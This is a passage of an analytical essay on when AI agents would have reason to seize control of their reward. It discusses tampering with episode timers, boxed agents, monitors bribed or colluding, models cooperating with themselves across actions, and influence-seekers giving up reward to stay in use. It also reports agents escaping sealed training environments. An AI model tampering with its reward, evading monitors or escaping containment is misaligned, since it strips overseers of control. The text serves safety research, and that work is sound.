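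One of his concerns is that the agent might tamper with whatever ends the episode. Suppose a timer sends a signal after an hour, and the agent counts all reward until the signal arrives. If the agent can disable the timer within the hour, its episode continues, and a plan that takes a week can become worthwhile. Whether an episode is short enough therefore depends on how long it would take to disable the timer, which may be much less time than seizing power would take.

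Whether a planner gains by stopping the clock that ends an episode depends on how its design defines the end. It gains if it adds up predicted rewards until an external signal arrives, but not if it adds up a fixed number of them, because later rewards never enter that sum. A trained policy doesn't compute such a sum unless it has learned to, and training could directly reinforce stopping the clock only if the policy sometimes did so during training and collected the extra reward.

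Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a remedy that applies to clocks as well as off switches. They train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. Such an agent would prefer a good hour to a bad hour but have no preference between an hour and a week, so it would have no reason to give anything up to turn one into the other.

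Even a short episode's reward can also become final long after the episode ends. Developers might score an hour's work immediately and then revise the score a year later, once they know how the project turned out. They would have good reason to do this, because it would teach the model to plan for lasting results. But it would also give the model a reason to influence events, and the people who judge them, throughout that year.

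### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent whose rewards are all final before its actions can affect the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by displaying text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1.

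The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step of the episode receives a reward of 0. If the operator never presses it, a time limit ends the episode. BoMAI learns from all earlier episodes but chooses its actions only for the reward of the current one. It might persuade the operator to do something after leaving the room, but by then that episode's rewards are already fixed.

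A human mentor helps BoMAI learn by choosing all the actions in some episodes. BoMAI is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the other episodes, it plans with the model of the world it considers most probable. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of calling on the mentor falls toward zero.

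The room alone does not make BoMAI safe, because what counts as its reward is still ambiguous. The reward could be the number the operator types (the distal model) or the number that the computer's memory ends up holding (the proximal model). If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models fit every past episode. Under the proximal model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a chain of events outside the room that later changed the stored number.

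The paper's solution is to bias the agent's prior toward world models that use less memory during an episode. Each model gets limited memory for calculations during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode has its prior probability multiplied by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

A model in which the operator's reward is final has to simulate only the room during the episode and can work out outside events later. A model in which outside events determine the reward must also simulate those events during the episode, because it needs them to predict the reward. If this takes 100 more cells and β is 0.5, the second model starts out about 10^30 times less probable than the first. The design thus tries to make Assumption 3 fail for the proximal models that would matter outside the room.

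According to the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI will eventually use only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. In a benign model, the episode's rewards do not depend on anything BoMAI's actions cause outside the room. The proof requires the true environment to be among the models BoMAI considers. It also assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption with an argument and some data on game-playing programs, but do not prove it. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

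The word "eventually" is a serious limitation, because the theorem allows BoMAI to use a dangerous model in early episodes and does not specify how many. Like AIXI, BoMAI is impossible to run in practice.

The box also limits the agent's usefulness, because the operator can use only what they understand and carry out of the room. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. It also has an incentive to keep the operator from leaving early, since opening the door sets the remaining rewards to zero. Cohen accepts such problems because people could survive them and adjust the system until it worked better.

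Composer's training is almost the opposite of this design. Its reward depends partly on whether an edit is still in the user's code later, so events outside the agent's computer are meant to affect its score. BoMAI would lose its protection if its developers began rewarding answers for how well they worked after the operator left.

### Incentives beyond the episode

A reward-seeking model might draw the boundaries of its episode differently from its developers. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one. An episode can be shorter than a conversation, as when a model receives one reward for doing a task and then another for reporting its own mistakes. It can also span many conversations, if developers give one reward for their combined work. A model that treated its entire period of use as one episode would have much more time to carry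 out a takeover and benefit from it.

Developers could try to shorten the horizon to a single action. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). MONA trains each action on a person's judgment of whether the action is generally good, similar to the approval Uesato and colleagues gave their agents in REALab. Redwood thinks this might produce a model that cares only about the reward credited to its current action, and that taking over with one action would be nearly impossible.

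However, such a model might cooperate with itself across actions. It could use an early action to help it gain control of the reward process later, expecting that it would then assign the early action a high reward. When choosing the later action, the model would have no selfish reason to repay the favor, but once it had control, doing so would require giving up almost nothing. The difficulty of cooperation therefore does little to reassure Redwood.

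The same possibility affects models that monitor other models. Redwood expects a monitor that seeks reward only in its own episode to report misbehavior, because hiding it would gain the monitor nothing and might lose it reward if developers found out. This contradicts Cohen's prediction that guards would change sides, at least while people can still recognize an attack when they inspect it. A more capable model might promise to reward the monitor after a takeover. Developers could make that promise harder to keep by deleting the monitor's records so that nobody could later train it on them, though a model in power might find other ways to reward it.

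Redwood also describes models that would give up reward to stay in use, which it calls influence-seekers. They would have a reason to look beyond the current episode because they want to shape how the released system behaves. They could arise when developers repeatedly remove models that visibly pursue reward, leaving models that pursue selection more patiently. Even a model that mainly wants reward now might have a slight preference about the distant future, and could act on it whenever doing so didn't reduce its reward. Redwood suspects that long-term goals would grow stronger if the model reflected on its aims.

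These arguments are about possible models, and experiments could check some of them. Redwood suggests an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated system. A model that wants only immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then not release it, while an influence-seeker should decline. The result would be hard to interpret if the model did not believe the offer, and training against the behavior could teach models to distrust such tests.

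*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes changing what models believe about the consequences of pleasing a grader. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which graders can affect whether it achieves its long-term goals, and another on documents in which they can't. If only the first copy followed its grader's preferences, it would probably care about more than its present reward. Højmark's published tests varied the grader's preferences but not its power.

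## Whether agent design is moving toward the cases where the argument holds

The reward-seizure argument is strongest for an agent that uses its own model of the world to plan for reward, values rewards far in the future, keeps receiving reward while it works, and can act on real systems. No widely used system had all of these features in 2026. Most of them are becoming more common, but in different systems.

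### Six indicators

Few developers publish how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining for its model DeepSeek-V3.2. In a narrow field, reinforcement learning can supply nearly all the data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

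More reinforcement learning gives reward more influence over what a model learns to do. It doesn't by itself produce an agent that compares plans by their reward, although o3's growing sensitivity to graders during training suggests that it can push a model in that direction.

Language models now write out long reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can include plans. But unlike MuZero and TD-MPC2, the leading models do not run a search that scores possible futures by predicted reward, as far as their developers have described them. World models that can support such a search are improving, but mainly in research on games and robots.

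OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: training in isolated environments, use by employees, and release, when its Codex agent can work on a customer's own computer. Agents get wider access and more freedom to act at each stage, but the training stage has become stricter.

| Feature | Recent indicator | Date | Direction | Assumptions it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
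| Share of training done by reinforcement learning | Post-training cost of DeepSeek-V3.2 above 10% of pretraining cost | December 2025 | Up | 2 |
| Explicit planning at run time | Reasoning in words, with no known search over predicted reward in leading language models | 2026 | Up for reasoning, little change for search | 2 |
| Learned world models | Dreamer 4 found diamonds in Minecraft after practising only in imagination | September 2025 | Up in research | 1 and 2 |
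| Task length | At least 16 hours at 50% success, by METR's measure | Spring 2026 | Up | 2 and 6 |
| Reward received in use | Cursor's coding agent retrained about every five hours | March 2026 | Up from a low base | 4 |
| Freedom to act on real systems | Agents on customers' computers, but no live internet in OpenAI's frontier training | November 2026 | Up after release, down in training | 4 and 5 |

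The directions are judgments, because only task length has a regular series of measurements behind it.

### Long tasks and long horizons

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

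The recent figures are uncertain. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest value is a lower bound. A correction in March had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. The January table implied that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

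A model can have a long time horizon in METR's sense without having a long reward horizon. It may finish a 16-hour task in much less than 16 hours and receive a single score for it, which nothing it does afterward can affect. An agent that adjusts a building's heating once a minute does only trivial tasks, but if it maximizes the sum of its temperature scores over ten years, it has a very long reward horizon and a reason to care who can reach the thermometer.

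Longer tasks matter to the argument in other ways. They are evidence of capability, which Assumption 6 requires. Training on them can also reinforce early steps that lead to reward only hours later, so a policy can learn to act for delayed reward, which training on single answers would not teach it. If episodes also become longer, tampering has more time to increase total reward. In the earlier example, the 18-minute limit on a worthwhile takeover in a 60-minute episode would become 4.8 hours in a 16-hour episode.

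### Agents that learn from experience

The clearest proposal for moving agent design toward the conditions under which the argument holds is a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that systems trained on human data are approaching the limits of what people already know, and that future agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

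"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes four changes to agent design. Agents would have continuous experience lasting months or years, instead of short conversations. They would observe and act through sensors, programs and laboratory equipment as well as text. Their rewards would come from measured consequences of their actions. They would plan using world models that predict those consequences, including the reward.

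One of their examples is a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices. Its reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, it would predict the effect on the user's heart rate and sleep, then correct its model as new readings arrived.

Such an agent would come close to meeting Assumptions 1 and 2, since it would model where its reward comes from and use that model to plan. With continued reward and a long stream, it would give up little by experimenting compared with what it could gain, as Assumption 4 requires. A wide choice of actions would make Assumption 5 more plausible.

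The long stream is easier to achieve than the discount factors of current agents suggest. An agent that acts once a minute needs a discount factor of about 0.999991 for an effective horizon of one year, at a tolerance of one per cent. If it chooses among plans that each last a day, 0.987 is enough. With day-long plans and Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, the agent's effective horizon would be more than four years. Silver and Sutton call for new methods of this kind, known as temporal abstraction, so that agents can reason over longer periods.

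Silver and Sutton call rewards "grounded" when they arise from the environment itself. Under the usual alternative, an expert judges an action without waiting to see its effects, so an agent can't discover a good strategy that the expert undervalues. This is a strong argument that grounded rewards can make agents more capable. But a grounded reward such as heart rate still reaches the agent through a wearable, a phone and a server, so the agent could still form either a distal or a proximal model of its reward. Silver and Sutton also suggest rewarding a science agent for lower measured levels of carbon dioxide. That agent could raise its reward by reducing emissions or by filtering the air around the monitoring stations. An expert who judged the second plan in advance could reject it, but the instruments would record lower carbon dioxide under either plan.

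Their discussion of risks covers lost jobs, misuse, systems that are harder to interpret and fewer chances for people to intervene, but not interference with the instruments. They do propose a safeguard against badly chosen goals, in which a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. This network would change over time in response to the user's satisfaction, so people could correct a harmful goal before the damage became severe.

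This would help with ordinary mistakes, but it makes the user's reported satisfaction another part of the process that delivers reward. An agent whose world model included the adjustment could also have a reason to prevent it, like the agent that walked around the user in Everitt and colleagues' grid. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the safeguard does not guarantee alignment.

They add that physical experience takes time, which may slow any rapid self-improvement. A drug trial can't finish overnight, however capable the agent is. This limit slows reward tampering much less, because a test with a camera and a sheet of paper takes seconds.

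### Money and laboratories behind the idea

Both authors have since started companies. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company as committed to reaching superintelligence by reinforcement learning. It has hired several people who worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. It has also arranged to use Google's computers to build what *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls reinforcement-learning "superlearners".

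Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he wants agents that build internal world models and learn while they operate, instead of training once on a fixed dataset. Oak Lab eventually hopes to scale such an agent to a trillion parameters, with learning and planning both happening as it acts.

Sutton and Javed favor continual learning because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". If he is right, one of the main technical reasons for freezing a model's weights would disappear.

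Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, has founded a third such company, Core Automation. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he too regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces. So far, these companies are better evidence of what prominent researchers and investors want than of which designs work.

### A planner with built-in costs

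Yann LeCun, a former leader of AI research at Meta, also wants agents that plan with world models, but his design does not depend on a reward from outside. He set it out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent estimates the present state of the world, proposes a series of actions and predicts the states s(1) to s(T) that would follow. A cost module scores those states, and the agent adjusts its actions to minimize

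C(s(1)) + C(s(2)) + … + C(s(T))

It then carries out the first action and plans again. Each cost C has two parts. The first is an intrinsic cost, comparable to pain or hunger, that engineers build in and training can't change. The second is a trainable critic's prediction of future intrinsic costs.

The design satisfies the planning part of Assumption 2 more directly than any language model does. It avoids the original form of the question in Assumption 3, because the cost function is part of the agent's program and the agent doesn't have to guess what its reward depends on. The agent also doesn't gain by planning to rewrite that function, provided it scores every predicted state with its current function.

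Cohen has argued that a known reward function doesn't solve the central problem, because the agent still has a reason to control the observations the function scores. LeCun's cost module scores an estimated state instead of a raw image. Like Hibbard's proposal to reward an agent for its beliefs, this helps only if the estimate is accurate. If one built-in cost is low when the people nearby seem happy, an agent whose state estimate can't tell a face from a photograph would have the same incentive as the agent that glued a smiling picture over its lens.

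### Why the leading systems remain further away

The most capable general systems are still pretrained language models. Silver, Sutton and LeCun all consider this approach too limited, but The Decoder notes that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still expect it to take AI much further. If they are right, the most important systems may never have the designs that best fit the argument.

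Users also give these systems goals in words, so the systems have less need to treat reward as evidence about what to do. In 2025, Silver and Sutton criticized current language models for limits that also protect against reward seizure. They wrote that the models mostly work in short episodes, carry little or no information from one episode to the next, and aim only for results within the current one.

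Training in simulations can preserve these limits even as tasks become more realistic. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a company that builds simulated workplaces where agents learn jobs. An agent's mistakes there affect only the simulation, and the trainers can reset the office after each attempt. This approach is the opposite of Sutton's, and there is now commercial demand for both.

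These protections are uneven. A system that is still a language model is less likely to satisfy Assumption 2 in full, since nobody has built a reward-maximizing search into it, but pretraining makes Assumption 1 more plausible. Words can be consistent with many goals, and short episodes offer less protection when agents can pass notes to their successors, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. Silver and Sutton's description is also dated. Some agents in that incident ran for days, and Cursor already trains on the consequences of its agent's edits.

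### Training pauses and isolation

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also shifted resources toward safety. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

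OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1. An agent training in a supposedly sealed environment had found a way to reach a chatbot on the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

A pause delays a system without changing its design, so it affects none of the six assumptions. The conditions under which OpenAI resumed training matter more. Its frontier models now train with no live internet access. They still have to learn to search the web and use online software, so the company built what cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* calls an "offline world" of stored web content. OpenAI also uses virtual machines to separate the models' work from the underlying computers, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they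 should not be able to reach.

These measures target Assumption 5, that some route to control is probably available. They also affect Assumption 4, because an agent behind several barriers has fewer easy ways to test where its score comes from. Limiting contact between agents helps restore the protection that short episodes are supposed to give.

Closing every route has proved hard so far. OpenAI had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and its testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services. The company patched them, but METR and Redwood Research later found several new vulnerabilities (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Cutting off the internet is also a better defense against attacks on outsiders than against reward tampering, because the program that grades a model's work may run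 inside the same isolated cluster as the model.

A model trained in isolation is not isolated in use, and it can bring habits it learned offline to a customer's computer, where it has access to real accounts and tools. As access widens, OpenAI relies increasingly on the model's alignment and on controls in the systems around it. OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

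If the policy lasts, it will move OpenAI's training away from Silver and Sutton's programme, since an agent cut off from the world can't learn from a continuous stream of real consequences. But OpenAI presents the policy as a response to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it may relax the policy as these improve.

### A system that does not act

Bengio and colleagues propose a more fundamental change, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a question-answering program that uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer. Both would track uncertainty.

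The system's training objective would be fixed and would not depend on how its answers affect the world. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, the system could answer questions about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. Otherwise, an election forecast might come true because it changed the result.

Such a system is meant to satisfy Assumption 1, perhaps better than any agent. It should be able to explain reward tampering and predict which agents will attempt it. It doesn't satisfy Assumption 2, because it doesn't choose actions to bring about a result. In the magic-box example, it could point out that putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera would show which of the two models is correct. People would then decide whether to run the experiment, and the system would gain nothing from the answer.

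Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. They suggest giving the agents themselves narrower knowledge (which would weaken Assumption 1), fewer available actions (Assumption 5) and shorter planning horizons (Assumption 4).

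The guardrail would leave the agent's incentives as they were. REALab's tampering detector worked well until an agent trained against it, and a guardrail could face the same pressure. The reply is that the Scientist AI's training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring it closer to them. This is an advantage in principle, but the 2025 paper is a research plan that makes its case without equations.

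A non-agentic system would also be easy to misuse. A short program could query it for the action that would lead to the most reward, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. Together they would form a planner with an excellent world model, very close to the agent in the original argument. The proposal therefore protects people only if those who control the system don't add that loop, or if the system's safeguards block such queries.

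### Cohen's estimates from 2022

Soon after publishing the argument, Cohen estimated how likely developers were to avoid its assumptions. He considered only agents advanced enough to take over the world, and he deliberately chose probabilities more favorable to human survival than the ones he believed.

He allowed a 3 per cent chance that fewer than ten groups would ever run such agents for long-term goals without taking care to avoid the assumptions. He then asked how often the assumptions might fail by luck among the agents that careless groups run:

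| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Probability that the share is at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 25% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 5% |

Luck would be enough only if every one of these agents broke at least one assumption. The estimates for the failure of Assumptions 2, 3 and 4 are 40, 35 and 30 per cent. They add up to 105 per cent, so these failures could cover all the agents, but only if they hardly overlapped. If the three estimates were independent, the chance of all three assumptions being met would be 3 per cent. Counting every combination, Cohen allowed 10 per cent for complete protection by luck. He allowed another 48 per cent for laws or other intervention that stops dangerous agents, which brought his upper limit for survival to 61 per cent.

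Nobody has built an agent of the kind he described, so these numbers have not been tested. But some of his reasons involved predictions about ordinary AI development, which can be compared with what has happened since.

On Assumption 3, he expected developers to build advanced agents on top of pretrained world models, which would make the proximal model easy to represent. This has largely happened through language models, whose pretraining provides much of the same knowledge. On Assumption 2, he thought some developers might unintentionally build agents that don't satisfy it, by keeping them close to a policy that imitates people. Many developers still do this when they fine-tune language models, though his 2024 work gave reasons to doubt that this constraint would restrain a very capable agent.

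His prediction about Assumption 4 has been less accurate so far. He expected continual learning to be so useful that few developers would give it up without a good reason, but most leading language models still have fixed weights between releases. Developers may have a good reason, because it is difficult for a model to learn new things without forgetting old ones. If that is the reason, Oak Lab's success would make his prediction more accurate.

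On Assumption 5, Cohen doubted that physical containment would become common without regulation, except among developers trying to break one of his assumptions. OpenAI isolated its frontier training after its own agents had escaped, and said it had decided for itself that this was the responsible thing to do. That is more voluntary containment than Cohen expected, but it still falls well short of the sealed room he described for his boxed myopic agent.
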